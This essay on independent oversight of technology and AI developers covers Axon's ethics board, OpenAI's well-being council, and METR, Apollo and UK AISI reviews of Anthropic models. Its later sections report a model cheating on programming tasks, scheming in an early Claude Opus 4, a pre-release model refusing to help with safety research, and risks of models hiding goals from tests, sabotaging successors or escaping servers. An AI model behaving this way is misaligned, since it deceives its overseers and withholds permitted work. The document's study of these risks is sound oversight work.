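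They apply this standard to Anthropic's trust, whose trustees can elect some of the company's directors. They call the trust "genuinely innovative", and its appointees now hold a majority on Anthropic's board. But the trustees serve only one-year terms, the agreement that governs the trust is not public, and shareholders' powers to override the trust are poorly understood. The short terms would matter most if the company decided on renewals, but Anthropic said when it created the trust that the trustees would choose their own successors.

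The override is harder to dismiss, especially now. Anthropic became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026, and its founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The founders could override the trust alone if that took a simple majority of shareholder votes, but they would have to persuade many other investors if it took a much larger one. The trust's independence from the people it is meant to restrain therefore depends a good deal on the size of the majority required.

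### Mauhn's ethics board

Few small developers could pay for a trust, a separate company and 21 part-time members. Mauhn, a company of three people, tried to get some of the same protection at almost no cost. It was researching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people can.

In July 2021 Mauhn's founder announced that the company had an ethics board of people from outside the company, and that its statutes, its governing legal document, defined the board's structure. *Mauhn Releases AI Safety Documentation* (Severens, 2021) also described a cap on profits and a declaration of ethical commitment that every founder, investor and employee had to sign before starting work with the company.

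Mauhn had nothing dangerous to oversee at the time, because its neural networks were small and could only sort things into categories. Severens wanted the structure in place early because investors would be very hard to persuade once the company was making large profits. This is a good argument, and it applies equally to the companion chatbot company's age limit.

In an online discussion of the announcement, one reader praised Mauhn for trying to lead by example but said they would never want to put so much responsibility on anything called an "ethics board". Severens replied that somebody has to have the responsibility, and that the only alternatives are the company itself or the government, through legislation. Severens thought the company was clearly not the safest choice. Severens also argued that legislation is usually passed only after the first incidents, which could be disastrous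 with AGI, and that it is too general for organisations whose algorithms are completely different. In Severens's view, an ethics board could be designed for one company and still be free of conflicts of interest.

The point about timing has held up well. Five years later, Yoshino and Lemos also argued that legislation is necessary but too slow to be sufficient. The claim about generality is weaker, because a law can require a result, such as a low rate of dangerous answers, without saying how the algorithm should work. An outside board is free of conflicts only if its members do not owe their seats to the founders, because a conflict of interest that biases a company's judgment of its own safety can also bias its choice of board members.

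The reader also asked whether governments, nonprofits or international bodies would be better places to develop AGI than a company. Severens agreed that a collaboration between governments or nonprofits would be better, but said that for someone with his background it had been much easier to raise money from investors. The reader also objected that Mauhn's technical plan, to educate AI systems much as people educate children, still needed mostly basic research. Severens accepted that the plan was basic and said it was less urgent while the networks were small.

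Writing the board into the company's statutes made it harder to abolish than if it had only been promised on a website. But shareholders can normally vote to change the statutes, and in a company of three people the main shareholders are likely to be the founders and their backers. The clause would protect the board properly only if shareholders needed the board's consent to remove the clause.

Severens hoped other organisations would adopt similar principles, and expected to update the documents about once a year. There seems to be no public record of the board deciding a case, or of what became of the company. Mauhn is therefore an example of a cheap design, but provides no evidence of whether the design works.

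### Whether a paid adviser can be independent

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that letting developers pick their own safety auditors creates a conflict of interest. It criticises proposals for governments to license private organisations that would compete to certify AI developers. The argument also applies to ethics advisers, who compete for clients too and can guess which opinions would lose them business.

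The conflict can do harm even if every adviser is honest. Suppose the chatbot company interviews ten ethicists, three of whom think no companion chatbot should accept users under 18, and the founders hire two of the other seven. Both advisers give their sincere opinions, and the company still gets the advice it wanted. Payment in advance and secure terms don't prevent this, because the bias comes from how the advisers were chosen.

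Defenders of paid advice can reply that a company can pay advisers without controlling them. The state pays judges, who regularly rule against it because the government cannot dismiss them for a ruling. Meta's Board has the beginnings of the same protection. The founding member who wrote in Just Security maintained that relying on Meta's money had not compromised the Board's independence, and had personally denounced Meta's retreat from content moderation. Advisers who take no money from developers still need funding, and other donors also have their own views. Many companies would realistically have no adviser if they did not pay for one.

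After 2028, Meta could more or less let its Board run out of money and close, whereas a government that dislikes its judges usually cannot do this to the courts. To address this risk, the founding member proposes an industry-wide fund, modelled on the funds for extending internet access that telecommunications companies have paid into. If 20 companies had to contribute, no single one could cut off the money to a board that had criticised it.

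AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance, under which an insurer that misjudged a developer's risks would lose its own money. Insurers would therefore have a strong incentive to judge carefully, but only about harms that lead to claims. For example, an insurer would look closely at how a companion chatbot responds to a user who mentions suicide, but would have much less reason to care whether a million teenagers spend their evenings with a chatbot instead of with friends, since nobody is likely to sue over that.

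On balance, an adviser seems able to take a developer's money and remain independent on a particular question if the developer has already paid, cannot dismiss her over her answer and did not make the appointment alone. The five founders could meet these conditions cheaply by paying the $26,250 for a year of support in advance, with no refund, and asking a university or an accelerator to choose the two advisers. The advisers would then lose no money that year if they told the founders to exclude minors. They would be less free to say so towards the end of the year if they hoped the founders would ask them back.

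## Authority: advice, veto and resignation

An adviser with a secure post and income can speak freely to a developer, but the developer can still ignore her. Her authority depends on what the developer must do after she gives her advice.

### Five degrees of authority

| Degree | What the developer must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | Nothing | Digital Catapult's consultations with start-ups |
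| Duty to consult | Ask before it decides | Axon's promise to discuss products with its board |
| Duty to answer in public | Publish a reply, which may be a refusal | Meta's replies to its Oversight Board's policy recommendations |
| Power to delay | Wait until the adviser has finished | Stanford's ethics panel, which holds up grants |
| Binding decision | Comply, or break a contract or a law | The Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts |

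A veto is a binding decision that can only stop something. An adviser with a veto over the companion chatbot could block a flirtatious new voice but could not order the founders to build a gentler one.

Founders can evade a duty to consult if its wording is vague. If they promise to consult their advisers before "major changes", they can decide that a change such as a new voice is minor. They can also wait until the day before launch to consult. The promise should therefore list the subjects it covers and specify how many days the advisers get.

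A company that has to answer advice in public must put its reasons in writing when it disagrees. Founders who would be embarrassed to publish "we kept this feature because users talk for 20 minutes longer" may decide to drop the feature. The duty is almost no burden when the company agrees with the advice.

The power to delay is most useful when the main danger is haste. It is less threatening than a veto, but a month's delay can be expensive if a rival is about to launch, so a company will want to limit how often an adviser can use this power.

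### Contracts and overrides

A company can make an ethics board's decisions binding by signing a contract with the board, provided that the board is legally separate. This is a stronger commitment than a promise on the company's website, which the company can easily abandon. The contract lists the questions that the company must submit and commits it to following the board's answers.

Even this contract cannot force the company to obey the board. Schuett and colleagues point out that the worst legal consequence of ignoring the board is contractual liability. English and American courts normally make a party that breaks a contract compensate the other side for its loss, and only exceptionally order it to do what it promised. But the board may lose almost nothing. If the chatbot company admits 15-year-olds against the board's decision, any harm falls on the 15-year-olds, who did not sign the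 contract.

The contract can deal with this by naming a sum in advance, although courts may refuse to enforce one that is far out of proportion to the interest it protects. Suppose the sum is $200,000 and teenage subscribers would bring in $300,000 a year. A company that cared only about money would pay and admit them. More generally, it would obey only if

cost of obeying ≤ agreed sum + cost to its reputation

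A company that has agreed by contract to follow an adviser's decisions may be able to break the contract and pay damages instead. Binding decisions are still worth having, because journalists, customers and investors can understand a broken contract, whereas a company can easily describe ignoring advice as a difference of opinion. Rights written into a company's shares or charter are usually stronger, since a court can enforce them directly. Anthropic's trustees have a right of this kind, but it covers the election of directors, not decisions about products.

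Few companies will accept binding decisions from an ethics board if they have no way to reverse them. Schuett and colleagues suggest an override clause, under which the company's directors could reverse a decision if they reached the same voting majority as the ethics board. The clause needs to define "the same majority". Suppose 8 of 11 ethics board members (73%) vote to stop a launch, and the company has seven directors. If the directors must match that percentage, six would have to vote for the override, because five make up only 71%. If both bodies only have to reach two thirds, five directors are enough.

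The need for an override is an obstacle when directors often disagree. It would do little to restrain the chatbot company, whose five founders are its directors and talk every day. A better clause for that company would require a 30-day wait and a published explanation before the override took effect.

### How voting rules change the outcome

Suppose that an 11-member ethics board can stop a launch only with the votes of two thirds of all its members:

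11 × 2/3 = 7.33, so it needs 8 votes

If seven members come to the meeting, they cannot stop the launch, even if all seven want to. They could stop it if the rule counted only the members present, as it does at Meta's Oversight Board.

| Rule for an 11-member board | Votes needed when all 11 attend | Votes needed when 7 attend |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of all members | 6 | 6 |
| Majority of members present | 6 | 4 |
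| Two thirds of all members | 8 | Cannot act |
| Two thirds of members present | 8 | 5 |

Part-time advisers miss meetings. If each of the 11 advisers independently misses one meeting in five, about one meeting in six will have fewer than eight present. When the voting rule counts all members, an abstention also has the same effect as a vote against.

Counting only the members present creates the opposite problem. If six members are enough to hold a meeting, four of them can commit the board of 11, and a company that chooses the date could pick one that suits the members who support it. A minimum attendance of eight would prevent this but would also make it harder to meet in an emergency.

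High voting thresholds favour whatever happens when the board does nothing. A two-thirds rule helps the company if the board must vote to stop a launch, but it helps opponents of the launch if the board must approve it, because four absences are then enough to block it. A founder negotiating a charter should look at what happens if the board doesn't act before arguing about the size of the majority.

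### Axon and face recognition in 2019

Axon's AI Ethics Board, which advised the company on AI in policing, was purely advisory. The board said its purpose was to guide the company, "not to formally approve particular products". Axon had promised to give the board a chance to discuss any new technology with substantial ethical risks, and to consult it before launching products that raised ethical concerns.

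From the start, some people thought this was too little. Forty-two civil rights and civil liberties groups told the new board in an April 2018 letter that real-time face recognition on body cameras was unethical whatever the safeguards. They also wanted people from heavily policed communities to be at the centre of the board's work. Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates Axon invited to join declined, some partly because members had to sign confidentiality agreements.

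The board spent more time on face recognition than on any other subject. It considered uses such as confirming the identity of a driver not carrying a licence, or finding people wanted on open warrants. Some looked less attractive once the board examined them. For example, most open warrants in the United States are for minor offences, so a camera that recognised everyone with a warrant would mainly lead to more arrests of people who posed little danger.

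In June 2019 Axon's ethics board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. The technology first had to become far more accurate and work equally well across races, genders and other groups, and even then the board might object. The board asked Axon to reply publicly and to commit to not developing face-matching products, which compare a face with a database, but it supported software that finds faces to blur them before the police release a video.

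Axon accepted the advice on 27 June, in slightly narrower terms. The board had asked the company to stop developing face-matching products, including for its online evidence store. Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech* quotes the chief executive, Rick Smith, as ruling out the sale of face-matching products on Axon's body cameras "at this time". Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board* describes Axon's promise as covering development too, but Smith has since said that the company continued research in its laboratory.

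This was still a public change of course on an important subject, though Axon may have given up little by making it. The board noted that no body camera had enough battery life to scan faces throughout an officer's shift, so Axon was giving up a product that it could not yet make properly. Axon's rival Motorola Solutions has also held back from using face recognition on body cameras to identify people proactively, citing its own ethical principles. Axon might therefore have waited even without a board.

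The board's members also claimed successes beyond face recognition. In their resignation statement, published by the Policing Project, they wrote that Axon had withdrawn a tool for collecting data from social media and had supported legislation on licence plate readers. They added that Axon had rejected their advice on other occasions, which they did not specify.

### The Taser drones

In 2021 Axon told its ethics board that it planned a Taser that could be mounted on a drone or robot. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) gives a detailed account of what followed, but it is one side's account, because its authors include all nine board members who later resigned.

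A Taser works at up to 25 feet, so police who face an armed person often use a gun instead. A flying Taser might save some of the people they would otherwise shoot. The board spent more than a year considering only this use, which seemed the most persuasive, and drew up 18 recommendations for a small trial. For example, the weapon would stay locked until a supervisor had confirmed that firing was lawful, local legislators would have to authorise the programme, and Axon would be able to disable the drones of a police force that misused them.

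The board then voted on whether Axon should run the trial with every safeguard in place. Four members voted yes because American police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year. Eight voted no. They doubted that police forces would enforce the rules, pointed out that the country has some 18,000 forces of very uneven quality, and expected a successful trial to lead to much wider sales. They also worried that rivals would copy the weapon without the safeguards.

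Eight votes out of 12 is exactly two thirds. Under the strict rule in the voting example, the motion would have failed if one of the eight had been absent. It would also have failed if the board had 13 seats, as Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022) says it did, because it would have needed nine votes. The vote was only advice, so its result had no legal effect either way.

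On 2 June 2022, less than three weeks after the vote, Axon announced it was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. A gunman had killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, nine days earlier. The plan differed in nearly every respect from the one the board had studied.

| | What the board evaluated | What Axon announced |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Helping police avoid shooting an armed person | Stopping mass shootings |
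| Place | A limited trial with a police force | Schools and other public places |
| Operator | An officer at the scene | A remote operator |
| Drones | Used when an incident arises | Installed in advance, possibly in ceilings |
| Cameras | Video from the drone | Networks of cameras streaming live |
| Board's view | Eight to four against | Axon had not asked for one |

Axon told the board about the announcement shortly beforehand, and members pleaded with the company not to go ahead. The board had briefly discussed school shootings as a possible use but had never evaluated that use or proposed safeguards. It also had not yet explained to Axon its vote on the smaller trial. Members also thought the idea was impractical, because mass shooters often wear body armour and a drone cannot open doors. Fortune (2022) reported that the operator could ram the drone into the attacker if the Taser failed.

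Nine members resigned on 6 June. Some accounts, including that of Schuett and colleagues, say nine of 11, but 11 was the size of the board in 2019. Fortune and the former members both say it had 12 members in 2022.

The members' main complaint was that Axon had broken its promise to consult them. They did not resign over its rejection of their advice. They wrote that they had always known they were "advisory only", and had prepared controls in case Axon went ahead with the smaller trial. The vote count supports this, because if the 12 who voted were the 12 who were members in June, at least one of the nine who left had voted for the trial.

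Smith replied that the members had left before the company could hear or address their technical questions, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. He had presented the announcement as the start of a public discussion. Axon could also argue that it had announced a plan, not launched a product, but its promise covered technologies it was still "considering". It could have started the discussion about drones in schools with the board members it paid to advise it. Barry Friedman, a law professor on the board, told reporters that Axon was "jumping over the head of the board".

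### Resignation as a sanction

Axon's operating principles set no penalty for breaking them, so the members could only penalise a breach by resigning. Their resignations quickly led Axon to announce that it was pausing the project. Eight members had voted against a much milder version, but that had not led to a pause.

The effect did not last. By January 2023, Smith was speaking to teachers, policymakers and the public to win support for armed drones. In September 2023, The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reported that Axon had bought a maker of military drones. The former members no longer saw Axon's plans early and could respond only to what the company made public.

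An adviser can resign only once, so threatening to resign usually gives her more influence than resigning. The threat is credible if she can do without the position, if several colleagues would leave with her, and if the company cares what outsiders think. The company can easily dismiss one person's resignation as a private disagreement, but when three quarters of a board leave on the same day, it has to answer questions about its own conduct.

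Confidentiality can weaken the effect of a resignation by preventing the adviser from explaining it. The Axon members could say why they resigned only because the company had already announced the drones. An adviser negotiating a contract should therefore ask for the right to state, in general terms, that she left over an ethical disagreement or because the company had not consulted her.

When advisers resign, the company can also replace them with other people. In late 2022 Axon set up an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, with 11 members in the United States and seven in Britain. Schuett and colleagues report that it gives feedback on a limited number of products. If the company selects those products, it can leave out the difficult ones.

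### Face recognition returns in Edmonton

In December 2025 Axon began testing face recognition on body cameras with the police in Edmonton, Canada. According to Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025), up to 50 officers would take part, and no other force had tested the system. The Associated Press reported that the cameras would look for 6,341 people whom the police had flagged, for example as violent or likely to escape, and 724 others with serious warrants. Officers would not see any matches, and staff would analyse the results later at the station. The trial would run only in daylight and finish at the end of the month.

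Axon (2025) described the trial as "early-stage field research", not a launch. Smith said the technology had become significantly more accurate and that testing it in real conditions would show which safeguards it needed. This argument has some merit, since the board had demanded evidence and laboratory tests are weak evidence of how the system performs with a moving camera on a winter street. Withholding matches from the officers also reduces the immediate danger to anyone the system misidentifies.

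In 2019, however, the board had set the condition that the technology perform equally well across races, and Axon's own statement suggests that it did not yet do so. The company acknowledged that distance, lighting and angle can reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people. Friedman told the Associated Press that Axon should publish its evaluations, and that neither police forces nor vendors should make such a decision alone. The Associated Press report quotes Axon's director of responsible AI but mentions no advice from the new council.

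The police also did not wait for another outside check, by Alberta's privacy commissioner, who received their assessment of the trial's effect on privacy on the day they announced the trial. Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial* covered the dispute that followed, in which one critic complained that cameras meant to monitor the police were now being used to monitor the public.

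Axon did not clearly break its word, because the phrase "at this time" had allowed it to change its mind. The promise itself was weak, because nobody outside the company had authority to decide whether the technology had become good enough, and most of the people who had set the test had left. A stronger commitment would have named the error rates that Axon had to reach for each group and required an outside body to check them before any trial on the street.

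### OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025. Its eight members were mostly researchers in psychology, psychiatry and the effects of technology on young people. OpenAI asked them to advise on what healthy use of AI looks like at different ages, how its models should behave in sensitive situations, and which safeguards help. Some had already advised on ChatGPT's parental controls, including the wording of the message that tells parents a teenager may be in distress. OpenAI said it remained responsible for its own decisions, so the council could only advise.

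On the day OpenAI announced the council, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the council's members had unanimously opposed the plan when OpenAI discussed it with them in January. One member warned that OpenAI could end up with a "sexy suicide coach", since some users had formed intense attachments to ChatGPT before killing themselves.

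OpenAI postponed the feature, and later in March the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the plan indefinitely. The council wanted this outcome, but the newspaper also described objections from employees and investors, and OpenAI was focusing on other products at the time. The council's advice may have been decisive or only one of several influences.

Outsiders cannot tell which, because OpenAI had no duty to publish the advice or its reply. The public learned of a unanimous objection from a newspaper. A duty to answer would have been a small burden on OpenAI in this case, since it ended up doing what its advisers had recommended, and its answer would have shown whether it agreed with their reasons.

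### Whether advisers should have power

Digital Catapult deliberately gave its advisers no authority, so that founders would speak openly. It reaffirmed the decision in 2020, adding that whether a company is ethical is usually not a yes-or-no question and that candid discussion was more likely to lead to real change.

A serious argument against letting an outside adviser shut down a product is that she may be told less, and so make worse decisions. Suppose the founders of a chatbot company discover that their bot has twice agreed with a user that life is not worth living. If their adviser can only advise, they have good reason to ring her that evening. If she can shut down the product, they may ring a lawyer first and send her a carefully worded letter two weeks later. She may also have to either approve or reject a complicated product when it would be more useful to change three sentences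 in the bot's instructions.

The evidence for the argument is thin. Digital Catapult was describing its own service and had no comparison group of companies whose advisers could give rulings. Its start-ups also had little reason to withhold information from advisers who would never name them publicly. Axon's board, which was also advisory, reported in 2019 that the company had never refused it information. Three years later, Axon told the board about the school drones only shortly before announcing them. Advisory status may make a company more open about its problems but not about the plans it most wants to pursue. Authority can also improve access, because a contract that grants an adviser a veto can include the right to see documents.

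The case for giving advisers power is that a company will often follow cheap advice without being forced to, but may reject expensive advice. Suppose an adviser makes ten recommendations, nine of which cost $5,000 each, while the tenth would cost $500,000 in lost sales. The company can adopt the nine for $45,000 and truthfully report that it follows 90% of its adviser's recommendations, while avoiding the one change that might have mattered most. Even well-intentioned founders may do this if they owe money to investors and feel that they have no right to give up the sales.

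Axon fits this pattern fairly well. It agreed to train its employees on bias and gave up face recognition when the technology was still poor, but it went ahead with the drones, which its chief executive believed in strongly. The pattern has exceptions, though. Withdrawing the social media tool presumably cost something, and OpenAI gave up a feature that would probably have made money.

Both arguments can be right about different decisions. The chatbot company could let its advisers make binding decisions on whether to admit minors and on what the bot does when a user mentions suicide, and treat their views on everything else as advice. It should sign this agreement while it has few teenage subscribers and would lose little revenue by excluding them. Having separate people to advise the founders informally and to decide whether to close the product would also help, although a company of five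 may struggle to pay both.

### The ethics-washing argument

Critics of corporate ethics boards often go further and argue that weak advice is worse than none. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Respected outsiders lend a company their credit.
2. The company can ignore what they say.
3. Because the company looks responsible, pressure for laws or for a change in its conduct falls.
4. Therefore the arrangement protects the company and leaves the public worse off.

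The claim about credit is plausible, and some advocates acted on it by declining to join Axon's board, although this meant giving up a chance to influence the company. Several had publicly criticised the board's terms. But members can also withdraw credit by resigning. The nine resignations drew far more attention to Axon's drones than letters from nine strangers would have, because the members had spent years working with the company. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, signed the critical letter of 2018. Its surveillance litigation director later joined the board and was among those who resigned.

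A company can ignore any advice that isn't binding, but that doesn't mean it will. Axon acted on some of its board's advice, and a company that changes its conduct is not ethics washing as defined here. But outsiders seldom see the advice. They know that OpenAI's council objected to erotica, but not how many smaller objections it made or how the company responded to them. Critics could check this if a company published every recommendation with its reply, and it's understandable if they assume the worst when a company refuses.

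The step about pressure is the least certain, because nobody seems to have measured whether legislators do less after a company appoints an ethics board. Axon's board encouraged legislators to act. In October 2019 it called for industry-wide regulation of licence plate readers, just as Axon was preparing to sell them, and it wanted elected legislators to authorise face recognition and armed drones. Its members believed that seeing police technology early helped them inform lawmakers. But the board's first report argued that companies should govern themselves to some degree while legislatures were slow to act, which a legislator could have cited as a reason to wait.

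In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti accepts that technology companies use the language of ethics to ward off regulation. But she argues that many critics wrongly treat ethics as nothing more than corporate boards and codes, a mistake she calls "ethics bashing". For Bietti, moral philosophy is a way of inquiring into what people should do, and it does not favour self-regulation over law. Someone who argues that a company should face a statute instead of an advisory board is making an ethical argument.

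Her objection defends ethics as a subject, but it does little to defend any particular board. An excellent philosopher can reason honestly for a year and still serve mainly to improve a company's image. She can check for this by asking the company to name one decision that it changed on an adviser's recommendation, where the change cost it money. If it cannot name one after several years, she should consider whether the company benefits more from her name than anyone else does from her advice.

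## Access: AI safety organisations inside frontier developers

Even an adviser with a veto will use it badly if the developer shows her the wrong things. Suppose the founders of the companion chatbot company choose 50 conversations for their two advisers to read. Probably none of the 50 shows the bot agreeing with a user that life is hopeless. If the founders send 5,000 conversations the evening before the meeting, the advisers will get through perhaps 30. The founders haven't lied in either case, but the advisers are giving sincere opinions about a product they hardly know.

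An adviser who first sees a model a week before launch can find only the faults that show up in that week. If she first sees it after launch, it is too late to recommend a delay. If she isn't allowed to publish her conclusions, only the developer learns them.

Frontier developers hold nearly all the evidence about how they train their models and what has gone wrong internally. Some have let AI safety organisations examine part of it. These organisations do mostly technical work, but one has described its terms of access in much more detail than ethics advisers usually describe theirs.

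### Confidentiality and the right to publish

A developer rarely shows an outsider anything sensitive without a nondisclosure agreement, a contract in which the outsider promises to keep certain information secret. This is reasonable, since competitors could use details of a training method, and thieves those of a security system. But the contract can also keep the adviser's opinion secret, depending on what it lets the developer do before she publishes.

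| What the developer may do | What the public can still learn |
|---|---|
| Hold the adviser to her promise of secrecy, but not edit her text | All her conclusions |
| Cut confidential details, with every cut marked | Her conclusions, and where details are missing |
| Cut passages without marking them | A text that may mislead |
| Veto publication, but not stop her saying that she did a review | That a review exists |
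| Veto publication and forbid any mention of the review | Nothing |

Publishing an adviser's report with unmarked cuts can be worse for the public than publishing nothing, because readers will take what remains for the adviser's whole opinion. An adviser should negotiate her right to publish before she starts work. At that point the developer doesn't know what she will find, so it has less reason to refuse.

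### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR is an American nonprofit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. In 2025 *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* argued that the company's models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of "sabotage", meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might poison its successor's training data. Anthropic described the exercise as practice for obligations that its own safety policy might later impose. It published the report with separate reviews by an internal team and by METR.

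The appendix to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) sets out the terms of the work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) does the same for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6.

| | Opus 4 and 4.1 (2025) | Opus 4.6 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Material | The uncut report, the internal team's draft review, sample test data, written answers, calls with staff | The uncut report, the internal team's draft review, answers to more than two dozen questions |
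| Time | 20 August to 26 October | 11 February to 4 March |
| Payment from Anthropic | None | None |
| Control of publication | Anthropic checked the text and changed nothing | Anthropic checked the text and could veto it, and METR reworded one minor point |
| Effect on METR's criticisms | From 6 significant and 17 minor issues to 3 and 9 | 2 significant and 6 minor issues dropped |

In 2025 METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One concerned the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Reviewers read this text for signs of bad intentions, but a developer that rewards harmless-looking reasoning during training may teach the model to hide them. Anthropic first replied that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on its models. When METR asked for details, Anthropic checked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.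 Nothing suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, but METR would have vouched for a mistaken claim if it had accepted the first answer.

METR also tried to check Anthropic's answers with the company's staff. It asked Anthropic to let employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object, and asked to interview people who had not yet read them. Anthropic called for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account matched the company's answers in substance.

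One interview is a weak check. Suppose that one in ten of the relevant employees knows an answer is wrong and would say so. If METR interviews *n* of them at random, its chance of hearing about the error is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

The chance is 10% for one interview, 65% for ten and 90% for 22. Employees who volunteer are also not a random sample, and one with something awkward to say may not come forward when her employer asks.

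The veto in 2026 was a serious restriction. METR explained that the arrangement was still a pilot, and that it wanted future checks to cover only confidential details. Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly throughout the process that it was conducting a review, so people would have noticed a veto. Even so, a reviewer who knows about a veto may soften her criticism to avoid it.

METR published fairly blunt criticism. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. But it was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model could not hide bad goals from the company's tests. It objected that the main evidence for the limits of the model's abilities was a survey of 16 employees. It also reported that the model had cheated in more than 10% of runs on one set of long programming tasks.

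Anthropic's revisions resolved some of METR's objections, mostly by explaining claims better or adding evidence. This made the report more accurate without making the model safer. METR also recommended changes to Anthropic's practices that would take more work than revising the report, such as increasing monitoring of its programming tool, Claude Code, from 10% to nearly 100%.

Both reviews came after Anthropic had released the models. METR (2026) acknowledged that it was more confident about Opus 4.6 because people had already been using it for weeks without major incidents. That track record is good evidence about risk, but nobody advising on whether to release the model could have had it.

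METR did not publish its next review until May 2026. It assessed another part of Anthropic's February risk report, on the danger that a model could automate research and development. By the time the review came out, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that neither the report nor the review applied to that model.

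OpenAI has similar arrangements with METR. After METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, Sato, a METR staff member, listed what METR had cut: details of a list of assumptions like Anthropic's, some long extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato said none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions. Outsiders can't check that, but they at least know what kind of material is missing.

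### Tests before release

Advice before a release is more useful, but usually more hurried. Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests whether models deceive people, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4. It found so much scheming that it advised Anthropic not to release that version, even internally. Anthropic released a later version after further training, and disclosed Apollo's finding and advice in the Claude 4 system card, a public document about the models' tests and risks.

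Anthropic later gave METR permission to talk to Apollo about what it had seen. METR also asked Anthropic about a "deceptive AI" persona in early versions of the model and what the company had done about it. Developers should routinely allow outside reviewers to talk to each other. If every reviewer's contract forbids this, a company can give each reviewer different information and nobody will combine it.

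Apollo had less success with Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo received early versions of the model less than two weeks before the release. The model's output often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test, so its good behaviour proved little. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because it would have needed substantial further experiments. This was probably the most honest result available, and ethics advisers should be equally willing to say when they have not had enough time.

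The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, so no developer can cut its budget, but it depends on developers for early access to their models. In its *Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, the institute tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as programming assistants in an AI laboratory. It found no confirmed sabotage, but a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the research. Anthropic reported that its next model improved significantly on such refusals, and METR then examined the passage containing that claim. The institute also funds and partners with METR, so the two are not entirely separate checks on a developer.

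### Eleos and the possible welfare of Claude

Eleos AI Research studies whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. In 2025 it assessed Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic published findings from Eleos alongside its own in the Claude 4 system card. According to NYU (2025), Eleos and Anthropic used interviews and behavioural experiments to document the model's apparent preferences. Both warned against taking the evidence at face value.

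The warning was necessary because a model learns to talk from text people wrote, and it may describe feelings to a sympathetic interviewer and deny them to a sceptical one. In 2026 Eleos assessed Claude Mythos Preview, again mainly through interviews. The summary *Eleos AI Research* reports that this model was much less suggestible than Opus 4 on such questions, though it readily spoke as if it had experiences and then qualified those statements. More consistent answers are easier to study, but a developer can train a model to give them whether or not it feels anything.

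In August 2025 Anthropic let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end some conversations with users. According to *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), the tool is for conversations that become abusive, and Anthropic introduced it explicitly as part of its work on welfare. No test could have settled whether to introduce it, because nobody knows whether Claude can suffer. An author at Eleos set out the ethical reasoning in *Claude, Consciousness, and Exit Rights*. The author doubted that Claude was conscious but tentatively supported the tool, because Eleos favours measures that also serve other purposes, cost little, carry little risk, and leave options open as people learn more.

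The decision also affected users, since someone who abuses a chatbot may be in distress. Anthropic told the models not to end a conversation if a person might be about to harm themselves or someone else. It is unclear how far Eleos influenced the tool, because Anthropic also had its own welfare programme.

### Ethical judgement and technical testing

All four organisations mix measurement with judgement, in different proportions.

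| Organisation | Technical work | Ethical judgement |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Estimating whether and how a model could contribute to a catastrophe | Whether the public has a fair claim to see a passage that Anthropic cut |
| Apollo | Measuring how often a model schemes | Whether the company should release it |
| UK AI Security Institute | Testing whether a model sabotages research | Hardly any in this test |
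| Eleos | Recording what a model says and does about its own preferences | What a developer owes to something that may or may not have feelings |

METR had to weigh Anthropic's legitimate interests against society's interest in openness when it assessed the cuts. It approved of the cuts overall, though in 2026 it thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage. Anthropic and METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but METR said little about the larger ethical question of whether that is low enough. Somebody still has to decide this, and most of the people who would bear the risk have never heard of the report.

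AI safety organisations bring technical skill that few ethicists have. They can also compare developers, and use what they learn from several companies' models to decide what to ask the next company. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026, on models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek.

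Safety organisations may know much less about the people who use the products. The 2025 sabotage report covered nine routes to catastrophe, including a model escaping from its developer's servers and a model distorting decisions in a major government. METR noted that the report did not aim to cover other harms. That is a sensible limit for a review, but a developer could work closely with METR for years without consulting a nurse, a teacher or a parent. Few of the psychologists on OpenAI's well-being council could tell whether a model was hiding its abilities, but they are better placed than METR to say how a flirtatious chatbot might affect a lonely teenager, and the companion chatbot company needs that expertise far more than it needs METR's.

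### Shared donors, job moves and the fear of losing access

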